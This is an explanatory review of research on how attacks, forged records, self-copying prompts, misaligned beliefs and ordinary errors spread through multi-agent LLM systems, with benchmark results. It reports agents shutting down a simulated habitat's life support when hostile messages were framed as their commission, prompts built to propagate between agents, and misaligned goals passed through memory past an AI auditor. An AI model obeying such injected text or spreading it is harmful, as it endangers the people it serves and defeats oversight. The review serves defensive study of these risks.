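Nobody seems to have repeated the three-route comparison on 2026 models, but *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) isolated the effect of the sender more cleanly. An agent ran the life support of a simulated four-person lunar habitat. After six routine shifts, messages attached to the telemetry began to include arguments that keeping the crew alive was not the agent's task. The messages were identical in every run of a given attack, but the description of their source varied. This was done mainly through the system prompt, which presented them as the agent's own commission, as communication from a peer or as unverified text.

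One model carried out the attack in every trial when the messages were presented as the agent's own commission, and refused in every trial when the same messages seemed to come from a peer. With the trusted framing, xAI's Grok 4.7 shut down life support in all six runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had it switched off at the end of a shift in 13 of 17. Habdank selected the scenarios because they worked well, so the differences between framings are more informative than the absolute rates, which are a poor guide to ordinary attacks.

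Here the peer was less persuasive than the trusted source, in apparent contrast to the malware result. The peer in the malware experiment was the agent's usual source of work, while the peer here was a colleague trying to change the agent's assignment. Authority explains both results better than a special trust in other AIs. It also fits *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), in which agents with lower status complied more often with unsafe requests from another agent.

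Results differ even on whether attacks work better through users' prompts or through documents. *LITMUS* (2026) reports that instructions placed in files or web content worked better than direct prompts on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the later version of the malware study found that users' prompts worked better than documents.

### Forged records and weaker readers

An attack can also pass between agents without containing any instructions. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records among genuine ones and asked agents 180 factual questions about the files. They used two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In some runs a strong model searched the files itself, and in others it had to rely on a cheaper model's report.

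With one set of forgeries, Claude Opus 5 gave the forged answer to 1 of 180 questions when it read the files itself and to 75 when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read them. With another set, GPT-5.6 Sol's forged answers rose from 0 to 44 when it delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra. Delegating to a model of the same strength produced 0 wrong answers for Opus and 1 for Sol, so delegation alone did not cause the errors. The weaker reader missed signs of forgery that the stronger one would have caught, and its report often left them out.

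Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, which goes a little too far. The complete system did much better than its weakest agent, Haiku 4.5, which gave the forged answer to 136 questions when it worked alone. The system was also hardly more likely to fail on the questions that Haiku had failed. The two sets of failures shared 57 questions, and 56.7 would be expected if they were independent. Delegation also adds little risk if the forgery already fools the strong model. A simpler forgery fooled GPT-5.6 Sol on 172 questions when it worked alone and on all 180 when it delegated.

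The researchers then delivered the same forged report in two ways. Agents adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as the result of a tool call to a sub-agent, but in only 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. Again, the peer had less influence than a source the agent had called on to do part of its job. Explicit instructions planted in the files failed wherever the researchers tried them, even in systems that accepted planted records.

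Bad advice can do similar damage. In *Under the Influence* (2026), a malicious advisor cut agents' task performance by an average of 40.6% from their own baseline. The models' own estimates of the malicious suggestions' value were negative, so a failure to recognize bad advice does not fully explain the drop.

### Prompts that copy themselves

All these experiments involve one or two handovers. For an attack to cascade through a larger system, each compromised agent must compromise others. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, gave an early demonstration of this with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They planted a malicious prompt in an email, a document or a web page that the first agent in a chain read. The prompt instructed each agent to pass it on. Most attacks counted as successful if the last agent produced the harmful output without revealing the prompt.

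Lee and Tiwari compared a self-copying prompt with one that did not copy itself. When agents could see the whole message history, copying raised the success rate for scams, malware links and manipulated content by about 14% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5. But in data theft, where several agents had to cooperate, the non-copying prompt did better in longer chains. When each agent saw only part of the history, self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often than with the full history, but the non-copying prompt rarely got past two agents.

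Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents met in random pairs. One infected agent spread the prompt to all 10 inhabitants in 4.7 turns on average, and to all 50 in a larger town in about 11. The larger town took fewer turns per inhabitant, which they describe as more efficient spread. This does not show that larger groups are more susceptible, because any contagion follows the same pattern while the number of infected agents is multiplying.

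The rapid spread in the town depended on a weakness in the memory system as well as on the models' tendency to obey. Agents retrieved only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and the prompt manipulated the importance score. Without that manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

### Why ideas spread less easily in 2026

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reaches a milder conclusion about newer models. The researchers put six agents on a software-writing team and "infected" one by prompting it to hold a belief and spread it. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. The infected agent could only send direct messages. To find persuasive wording, the researchers had another model repeatedly rewrite the infected agent's prompt and kept the versions that spread best.

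The harmless beliefs spread more easily than the harmful ones. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the infected agent could reach only one teammate, the belief usually failed to spread from that teammate to the rest. A brief warning in their system prompts made the agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

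The newer models may be harder to manipulate, and, as in the factory example, a modest improvement at each handover would have a large effect on a chain. However, the two studies differ in much more than the models. Lee and Tiwari tested whether agents would carry out and forward an instruction, while Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether they would take up a belief. The later study also used a stricter measure, counting an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief, so an agent that only passed the message along would not count. Its agents also had a coding project to finish, whereas the inhabitants of the simulated town had no task from a user. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that idle agents were more susceptible.

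The Cooperative AI Foundation reads the newer result as showing that the spread of misaligned ideas is currently easy to mitigate, but adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. The ideas that would spread in a real group of agents may not resemble those researchers evolve in a laboratory. The route of spread also matters. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that every frontier model tested could pass misaligned goals to later agents through stored memory, and that an AI auditor only reduced the rate from 71% to 34%.

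To separate these explanations, researchers could test the 2024 prompts and the 2026 beliefs on the same set of old and new models, with the same memory system and definition of infection. Running each combination with and without the warning would show whether the newer models resist by themselves or mainly because of the warning.

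## Injecting an error and following it through the system: REPA and ErrPropBench-10

Tests of attacks reveal little about how far an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date in a research summary, will spread, because attackers design malicious prompts to spread. Researchers can measure the spread of an ordinary mistake by inserting a known error and comparing the result with a run that lacks it, a method engineers call fault injection.

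Yu and colleagues used fault injection to follow errors from agent to agent. They also built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, and a mathematical model, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), which predicts how strongly an injected error will change a system's final output. In their experiments, an error given to a single agent did little harm on average. Other experiments show that one faulty message can ruin almost every run if the remaining agents have no other way to get the information.

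### Running each question twice

The system answers each question twice. In one run, a language model makes a small, fluent change to a chosen text, such as replacing a name, date or quantity. The reference run uses the same agents, prompts and workflow without the change. The reference answer doesn't have to be correct, because the comparison is only meant to show the effect of the change.

A scoring model then compares the two runs at every agent's input and output. It rates how far they differ from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual errors, hallucination (invented content), unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. Scoring both input and output helps distinguish an agent that only received a bad message from one that made it worse. A separate judge decides whether the final answer is correct.

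A discrepancy between the two runs can be an improvement, since the changed run may happen to avoid a mistake in the reference run. The scoring model therefore also rates how severe the errors are in each run.

Yu and colleagues tested three open models from the Qwen family, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters. They ran each model in six multi-agent workflows: a chain, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with a fixed number of feedback rounds, and a mesh. They also ran three single-agent baselines, but each made only one call to the model, so their budgets were not comparable to those of the workflows.

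ErrPropBench-10 contains 1,500 questions in ten settings. Three settings use existing datasets, such as HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. For the other seven, GPT-5.6 used source texts to write questions on subjects such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each setting has 100 questions for fitting a model, 20 for validation and 30 for the final test.

The subject questions come in groups of five that share a set of facts, and each group goes into a single part of the benchmark. This stops answers from leaking into the test, but it also means the 30 test questions on a subject cover only six sets of facts. The main accuracy and prediction results come from HotpotQA alone, so 1,500 is not their sample size.

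### From one agent's response to the whole system's

REPA builds its prediction in four steps:

1. **Input assembly (*A*).** The model estimates how the discrepancies in the messages an agent receives, together with any error injected there, combine into a discrepancy in its whole input.
2. **Agent response (*M*).** It estimates how a discrepancy in the agent's input changes the agent's output. *M* is a table of four rows and four columns, because one kind of error can turn into another. A wrong date in the input might lead the agent to invent an event that fits it, for example.
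3. **Composition.** Starting from the measured discrepancy at the point of injection, the model works through the agents in the order in which they ran. Each predicted output feeds into the predicted inputs of later agents. An agent that runs three times in a feedback loop counts as three agents, so the calculation always ends.
4. **System-level map (*G*).** The model adds up every route from the injection to the final answer.

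If *z* is the discrepancy at the injection point, the predicted discrepancy in the final answer is *Gz*, where

*G* = *C*(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ)*MB*.

Here *B* describes where the error enters, *W* describes how a discrepancy in one agent's output passes through the next agent, and *C* picks out the final answer. *I* is the identity matrix, which covers the case where the agent that receives the error also writes the answer. *W*² covers routes with two links between agents, and *L* is the number of links on the longest route.

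Yu and colleagues estimated *A* and *M* for each agent from one set of questions, using a regression that allows no negative coefficients. They then fixed these estimates and made predictions for other questions, using the discrepancy measured at the injection point but no data from the agents further along.

### A chain of three agents

The arithmetic is easier to follow with one scale instead of four. Suppose three agents form a chain, each reading only the previous agent's message, and the injected discrepancy is 1. An agent's response is its output discrepancy divided by its input discrepancy.

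| Response of each agent | After the first agent | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.73 |

With a response of 0.8, the error shrinks to about half its size, and with 1.2 it grows by almost three quarters. Small differences between agents therefore matter more in longer chains.

A response of 0.8 could mean either that each agent removes a fifth of the error, or that each agent accepts the whole error in 80% of runs and rejects it completely in the rest. The averages would be the same, but in the second case the full error would reach the end in 51% of runs and vanish in the others. A company worried about rare, expensive failures would need to know which of these happens.

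Extra connections can make a system amplify an error even when every agent reduces the error it receives. If the first agent in the 0.8 chain also writes directly to the third, the third agent's input contains discrepancies of 0.64 and 0.80. If these add up to 1.44, its output discrepancy is 1.15. The error grows because it reaches the third agent by two routes.

These examples also show that REPA's equations don't account for the maximum score of 1, so they can predict discrepancies that cannot occur, such as 1.15 or 1.73. The chain with a response of 1.2 can behave as predicted only if the injected discrepancy is below about 0.58. Above that, the true growth has to level off.

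A linear model also assumes that doubling an error doubles its effect, but an agent may overlook a small error and reject an obvious one. Since REPA's coefficients cannot be negative, it can never predict that a larger error will do less harm. Yet in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that three of six systems running GPT-3.5 performed better when they raised the share of faulty lines in an agent's code from 40% to 60%. They attribute this to the errors becoming so noticeable that other agents asked for corrections.

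Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, handle the upper limit differently. They model the share of agents that have adopted a single false claim. Only agents that have not yet adopted it can do so in the next round, so growth slows as the share approaches 100%. In their model, a rare claim starts to spread if *βρ* > *δ*, where *β* is the chance that a message passes the claim on, *ρ* is the spectral radius of the network (a measure of how strongly its connections feed back on themselves), and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop the claim.

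This condition does not detect the risk in a one-way chain. Such a chain has no feedback, so *ρ* is zero, but an error can still travel from one end to the other. REPA avoids this problem because it adds up the routes in a finite run instead of testing whether the error would grow forever.

### Shared errors did much more damage than local ones

Yu and colleagues use "common exposure" for an error in the shared input and "localized exposure" for an error at a single agent. The mean accuracy losses reported earlier, 16 to 27 percentage points for common exposure and about 2 to 4 for localized exposure, come from HotpotQA. Accuracy was lower under common exposure than under localized exposure in every combination of model and workflow.

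The larger drop is good evidence that these systems are vulnerable to a common cause, so checks on the shared input are needed more than checks on messages. Calling that drop a cascade would overstate the cascade effect at least fourfold.

The small drop does not show that cascades are negligible, because only a correct answer can become wrong, and the 14-billion-parameter model answered 38% of questions correctly in the mesh before any injection. A 3-point drop from 38% would mean losing about 8% of its correct answers.

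Yu and colleagues also do not give the number of questions behind this comparison, so its precision is unclear. Suppose there were 100 questions, and the error turned eight right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. The net loss would be 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 10. Averaging over six workflows narrows the interval, but if the workflows all answered the same questions, it does so by less than averaging over six separate samples of questions would.

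More accurate models were not necessarily more robust. Without an injected error, the largest model was the most accurate in every configuration, but its multi-agent systems lost 21 to 33 percentage points under common exposure. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy in the feedback workflow fell by only 6 points, from 34% to 28%. This may be partly because the larger model had more correct answers to lose.

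Xie and colleagues' results look much more alarming. After they seeded one false claim, it eventually spread to between 82% and 100% of the agents, depending on the topology. They counted only agents that repeated or relied on the claim, not those that mentioned it to reject it. The two findings do not contradict each other, because adoption by most agents and a wrong final answer are different outcomes. A study of cascades should measure both outcomes.

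### When there is no second source

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best reason not to treat a drop of 2 to 4 points as typical. They dropped, delayed, shortened, corrupted or replaced messages between agents working on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, and compared these runs with matched runs that had no fault. The planned fault took effect in 15,882 runs.

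In one arrangement, a chain, a planner instructed a worker, whose evidence went to a verifier and then to an agent that made the final decision. In another, a supervisor did the planning, checking and deciding. The third, which Zhou and colleagues call "Flat", was the chain with one extra connection that sent an unaltered copy of the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent. When an error was injected, Flat succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the chain in 3.3% and the supervisor arrangement in 3.2%.

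The extra connection helped only when it carried the missing information. When the fault removed the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, the connection raised the success rate by about 67 percentage points. When the fault hit an earlier request or observation, it changed the rate by less than 1 point, because the worker often had no good evidence to send by either route.

Agents could sometimes recover without a second connection by looking again. In 110 of the website administration runs, the researchers removed a tool result while the worker was still exploring the site. The worker later obtained another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. The researchers did not assign runs to these two groups at random, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap.

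The 3% success rates need careful interpretation, partly because they include tasks that a system would have failed even without an injected fault. Some tasks also required the right supporting evidence to arrive, so a run could count as a failure despite a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues describe one such run, in which an agent accepted a message with three required fields missing. A missing message is also a different problem from a plausible false one, and what we can conclude from an agent's failure depends on whether it could have noticed the fault.

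The damage also depended on the task, so no single "cascade rate" could describe even this one arrangement of agents. With the extra connection in place, corrupted evidence led to failure in 99.6% of the shopping runs but only 3.1% of the software runs. Incomplete evidence led to failure in 53.0% of the shopping runs and 100% of the software runs.

A second source may also explain why local errors did so little harm in Yu and colleagues' tests. When they gave the error to one agent, any other agents that read the shared input still had a clean copy. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but researchers could do so by repeating the localized tests with and without the other agents' clean copy.

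### Faulty agents in earlier experiments

The same idea helps make sense of older results from Huang and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. Averaged over coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones.

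Hierarchies did best in these tests, but Zhou and colleagues' supervisor did as badly as their chain. The two teams meant different things by "hierarchical". Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of their hierarchies to a top agent that saw several agents' versions of the same answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues' supervisor depended on one worker. A topology's label is therefore a weaker guide to its resilience than whether the deciding agent has a second source of information.

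Huang and colleagues' ranking of topologies is also less reliable than it looks, because they tested only two systems per topology, and the systems differed in their roles and prompts as well as their connections. Their drops are larger than those from Yu and colleagues' localized errors partly because they inserted more errors. By default, they changed a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message from the faulty agent.

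Two of their other findings are useful for designing tests. Faults in agents that assign work did more harm than faults in agents that carry it out. In the coding system MetaGPT, for example, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Inserted errors also sometimes improved the results, by up to 12.1% in a debate system. In one coding case, an obvious inserted error prompted another agent to ask for a correction, and the revised code also fixed a mistake that was already there. A test that only measures harm would miss these improvements and could overstate the average damage.

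### Why the right order can come with the wrong size

REPA is quite good at predicting which conditions will produce the larger discrepancies. Yu and colleagues compared it with simpler methods that predict the final discrepancy from the injected one and ignore what happens in between. The table gives the range across the three models. Rank correlation is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and about 0 if it is no better than chance. Mean absolute error is the average difference between the predicted and actual discrepancies, on the scale from 0 to 1.

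| Method | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier for all kinds of error | 0.04 to 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| One multiplier for each kind | 0.09 to 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.28 |
| Direct regression with links between kinds | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

REPA ranks workflows by discrepancy far better than the other methods do, but it estimates the size of the discrepancies only slightly better. An average error of almost a quarter of the scale is large. If the true discrepancies in three workflows were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, predictions of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 would rank the workflows perfectly but still be off by 0.33 on average.

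Mistakes in the estimated responses can easily have this effect. If the true response of each agent in a three-agent chain is 0.8 but the estimate is 0.9, the prediction is 0.73 instead of 0.51, about 42% too high. If the estimates for other workflows are too high in the same way, the order will hardly change. The rank correlation also compares averages for whole conditions, in which random variation partly cancels, while the mean absolute error compares predictions for individual questions.

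ErrPropBench-10 shows the same pattern across subjects. Rank correlations range from 0.50 to 0.93 and average 0.81. On DNA, the correlation was 0.93 and the mean absolute error only 0.02. On photosynthesis, the ranking was still good, with a correlation of 0.82, but the error was 0.39. A developer could therefore use REPA to decide which workflow to strengthen first, but not to certify that a discrepancy will stay below some limit. REPA also predicts changes in content, not the probability that a system will fail.

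Yu and colleagues also used the fitted responses to decide where to intervene. They disabled some agents by replacing their instructions, then restored the one agent that each selection method chose. Restoring REPA's choice raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%. In another test, they gave retrieved documents to one selected agent, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. These results suggest that REPA can find useful places to intervene even when its predicted sizes are wrong.

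### The scores that the audit did not check

All these predictions depend on the model that scores the discrepancies. Yu and colleagues audited candidate scorers on 200 pairs of HotpotQA outputs. They had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the same pairs under two prompts and used the average as a reference. They measured agreement with Lin's concordance coefficient, which, unlike ordinary correlation, penalises a scorer for getting the size of the changes wrong. A scorer whose changes were always half as large as the reference's would correlate perfectly with it but have a concordance of at most 0.8.

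The two reference models agreed well on factual errors, with a concordance of 0.93, but less well on hallucination, at 0.75. The better candidates' agreement with the reference was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucination. Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-v4-Pro, partly because of its cost, and concentrated on the factual error and hallucination scales. The audit did not inject errors of the other two kinds separately, and the scorers agreed less consistently on them.

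This is reasonable support for the factual scores, but it does not check them against human judgment. Language models tend to make similar mistakes, so they can agree on a wrong score.

The more serious problem is that the audit does not cover the scores behind REPA's rank correlations. These came from an older procedure, in which the scorer rated the discrepancy directly instead of grading each run separately. The researchers also told the older scorer which error they had meant to inject and instructed it not to treat this as evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure was not fully blind and that the audit does not retroactively validate the older scores.

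A scorer that expects an error may find traces of it in both an agent's input and its output. Errors would then seem to pass through agents more reliably than they do, and the predicted and measured discrepancies could agree because they share the same bias. This bias doesn't easily explain why REPA beat the simpler methods, since they used the same scores, but it makes the correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 less certain. Rescoring the stored runs with the audited procedure would resolve much of this uncertainty. The bias doesn't affect the drops in accuracy, because a separate judge compared the final answers with the correct ones.

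### Errors that weaken along a chain

Errors can also shrink without a check designed to catch them. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on reference facts and a language model's judgment.

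The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains. Dividing the last score by the first gives what Jamshidi and colleagues call the amplification factor, which was 0.84 for two agents and 0.64 for three. Values below 1 mean that the errors weakened overall. (Other studies use "amplification" for quite different things. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), it means the extra running time divided by an injected delay, with a mean of 48.1 and a median of 13.9 in one system.)

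The average combines claims that improved with claims that got worse. When Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive agents, they classed 35.2% of the transitions as corrections and 19.4% as weakened hallucinations. Another 21.3% preserved a hallucination and 7.3% made one worse. In 11.4%, the next agent dropped the claim, which can lower the score without correcting anything. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains.

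The scores might have fallen because each agent corrected the one before, or because the later models hallucinate less by this measure. The design doesn't separate these explanations, because GPT-5.3 apparently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for the first position to six decimal places, and LLaMA's equals the average for the third.

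A further experiment varied the order of the models, which helps to separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 to 0.338 when it went last, so receiving earlier answers does seem to have lowered its score. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored lower still, at 0.263 to 0.271. On these figures, position in the chain accounts for roughly 0.09 of the 0.15 fall, and the change of model accounts for the rest. Accuracy may have fallen mostly because the model changed, since GPT-5.3's accuracy was about 0.79 in either position.

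This estimate is rough because it combines different sets of runs, and only final scores are available for the order experiment. The chains also contained the models' own errors, and there was no matched run in which the first agent was correct. The results therefore show that later answers can contain fewer hallucinations, but not how many of the remaining ones came from the first agent. Jamshidi and colleagues announced tests of chains with injected errors, which could have shown this, and of chains with five and seven agents, but they give no separate results for either.

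## Faults in tool results and messages: what adopting an error proves

An agent that passes on another agent's error may have had no way to detect it, like a procurement agent that sees only an inflated forecast. Reid and colleagues claim that agents typically accept each other's errors uncritically. To show that an agent did so, researchers have to show that it had evidence against the error before using it.

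*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this requirement. In many runs, an agent adopted an error but saw the contrary evidence too late or not at all.

### A booking change that never happened

In one of their tests, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a reservation. The agent calls the booking tool, and the researchers block the change but let the tool report success. If the agent looks up the reservation again, it will find the old flight, which contradicts the report.

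Suppose the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, and only then looks up the reservation. In another run, it looks up the reservation first, sees that the old flight is still listed, but gives the customer the same false answer. A test that scored only the answer would give both runs the same result, even though the agent ignored evidence only in the second.

He et al. define an injected fault as a change that makes a tool convey a false statement while the authoritative record supports a different one. An agent adopts the fault if it treats the false statement as true in a message, a tool call or a handoff. Using the statement only to check whether it is true does not count as adoption.

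Valid counterevidence must meet five conditions. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty one, concern the same booking or item, concern the same state or request, be unaffected by the injection, and be enough, given what the agent already knows, to contradict the false statement. The last condition excludes a lot of relevant information. For example, an agent cannot use a product page listing the available options to refute a wrong option in a customer's order until it knows which product variant the customer ordered.

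The researchers then compare the moment when counterevidence has fully reached the agent (*T*ᴇ) with the moment when the agent first uses the affected fact (*T*ₛ):

- **Before:** *T*ᴇ < *T*ₛ, so the agent had the evidence when it used the fact.
- **Late:** *T*ₛ < *T*ᴇ, so the evidence arrived after the agent had used the fact.
- **Absent:** the evidence never appeared in the run.

### How often agents adopted the faults

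He and colleagues injected four kinds of fault into simulated airline and retail customer service. They tested five agent configurations, each with a different model: two from DeepSeek, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each kind of fault had 30 cases. In every case, the agent could have found evidence of the error through ordinary lookups before it needed the affected fact. They tested each model only on cases it had already solved without the fault. Including repetitions for three of the models, there were 1,191 runs with faults.

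The table uses one run per model and case. The 57 in the last row comes from adding up the results for each model.

| Fault | Adopted, all runs | Adopted, counterevidence before first use |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an impossibly early date | 149 of 149 (100%) | 149 of 149 (100%) |
| Payment type switched | 89 of 150 (59%) | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| Wrong product option in an order | 47 of 58 (81%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
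| Booking change reported but not made | 101 of 141 (72%) | 17 of 57 (30%) |

The return dates best support the claim that the agents accepted errors uncritically. The tool result with the wrong date also included the outbound flight, so the agent could have seen that the customer would be flying home before leaving. Every agent used the wrong date anyway. But to notice the problem, an agent had to compare two dates that nobody had asked it to compare.

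With the suppressed booking changes, however, agents adopted the error in 72% of all runs but in only 30% of the runs in which they had already seen the unchanged booking. "Typically" would fairly describe only the first figure. The result for product options falls in between, at 15 of 25 cases, but it is less secure because a stricter rule for which cases to include changes it to 6 of 13.

### What the late and missing evidence can support

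Agents adopted the false report of a booking change in 101 runs. Counterevidence appeared before agents first used the report in 17 of these runs, afterwards in 27, and never in the other 57.

Only the 17 runs show agents adopting an error despite contrary evidence. In the 27 runs, the error spread before the agent checked, so these runs don't show what the agent would have done if it had checked earlier. In the 57 runs, the error spread and the agent never obtained the evidence that would have exposed it.

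Failing to check can reasonably be called uncritical too, since a lookup would have exposed the error in every case. But the remedy is different, because a rule that the agent must read a booking back after changing it would help an agent that doesn't look, but would do little for one that looks and carries on regardless. Trusting a tool that reports success is also often sensible, because checking everything takes time and money.

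By the end of these runs, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late had stopped endorsing the false claim, whereas 14 of the 17 that saw it beforehand still endorsed it. Late checking can therefore lead an agent to change its position, but it doesn't undo anything a customer or another agent has done in the meantime.

The models also differed greatly in whether they looked.

| Model | Evidence before first use | Evidence late | Evidence absent |
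|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

DeepSeek-v4-Pro adopted the error in all 30 runs, but it never saw the unchanged booking, so its score doesn't measure how it treats contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw that evidence first in every run and adopted the error once in 29 runs. DeepSeek Flash also saw it first in most runs, 25 in all, but the published totals imply that it adopted the error in at least 13 of those. These two models respond differently to the evidence, and the overall adoption rate combines that difference with how often each model looks at the booking.

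The agents chose whether to look, so the comparison doesn't prove that seeing the evidence prevents adoption. A model that checks its work may be more careful in other ways. A separate test on four of the models gives some indication of how much checking matters. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking back, the number of runs with evidence before first use fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs (66%) to all 115. The adoption rate for the same models and the same fault therefore depended on a detail of the interface.

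SSCBench tests agents that use tools, not a network of agents, so it doesn't measure cascades. Its rates may also not apply to messages between agents. In Wang and Mannby's tests, agents adopted a forged report almost twice as often when it arrived as a tool result as when it came from a peer. The distinction between early, late and absent evidence still applies, because messages, like tool results, can contain false statements.

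### When the model already knew the answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, used a different test of whether an agent could have recognized an error. They gave each of 14 models three unaided attempts at each question and counted the model as knowing the answer if it was right at least twice. They then corrupted what the model received from a web search, a sub-agent or a program that ran its code.

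| Source of the error | Adopted, all questions | Adopted, answer already known |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The sub-agent test is the closest to a multi-agent system. The main agent asked for document summaries and received five sentences for each document, one of them false, without the source text. The agent adopted the false sentence more often for papers published after the model's training, where it had little to check the summary against. The 26.8% is a fairer measure of misplaced trust, although its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 41%. In a harder task, where agents answered questions about long documents through a sub-agent, the corresponding figure was 91.9%.

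A model's memory is weaker counterevidence than a booking record. An agent should often trust a search over its memory about who currently holds an office, so some of these changed answers are sensible. But all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted search results. Some agents stated the correct answer in their reasoning and then gave the user the wrong one. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify reduced the adoption of errors from all three sources and largely preserved accuracy when the sources were right.

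Agents do sometimes repair errors. *MASIF* (2026) reports that agents in multi-agent systems corrected their own step-level errors in 20.3% of cases and worked around them in 14.3%. An orchestrator intervened in 9.8%, and a peer repaired the error in only 1.4%. This last figure is a share of all errors, including those that an agent fixed for itself, so it is not strong evidence that peers accept each other's errors uncritically. The relevant share would count only errors that reached a peer with enough information to recognise them.

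### Messages that were lost, late, incomplete or wrong

Zhou and colleagues' experiment on faulty messages shows how much the chance of noticing an error depends on the kind of fault. They built their three arrangements of agents with AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems, and ran them on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their main test covered six faults. One was the loss of a request on its way to the worker, and the other five affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent.

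Overall, 80.2% of the faulted runs failed. Among the runs whose fault-free counterpart succeeded, 96.5% to 97.2% failed in the chain and supervisor arrangements, depending on the model. When the decision agent also received a direct copy of the worker's evidence, 36.8% to 61.6% failed. These last figures somewhat overstate the damage, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on a second attempt even without a fault.

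Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the system carries on without immediately rejecting the message or stopping, and the task later fails.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence missing required content | 76.2% |
| Evidence with changed content | 26.3% |
| Outdated evidence | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

An incomplete message can still look normal, which can make it harder for the system to notice than the gap left by a lost one. Faults that produce an explicit error are easier to handle. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) exposed single agents running on older models to faults such as timeouts and rate limits. Agents with a simple design recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors, and those with a more complex design recovered from 35 of 52.

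A silent failure shows that nobody detected the fault in time, but not that anybody could have. An agent can notice a missing field if it knows which fields to expect, but a changed price may be impossible to spot when the worker's message is the only source for it.

With the extra connection, the decision agent had an unaltered copy of the evidence. When the evidence had been changed, its success rate was about 42 percentage points higher than in the chain. This is the closest the experiment comes to providing counterevidence before use. The decision agent may have compared the conflicting versions, or it may simply have relied on the unaltered one.

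A successful final result can also hide errors that agents accepted along the way. In a smaller test with the extra connection, every faulted run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent accepted faulty evidence. Adding an automatic check of the evidence prevented this, so a program that knew what the message should contain could detect the faults. The agents were careless only if they had that information too.

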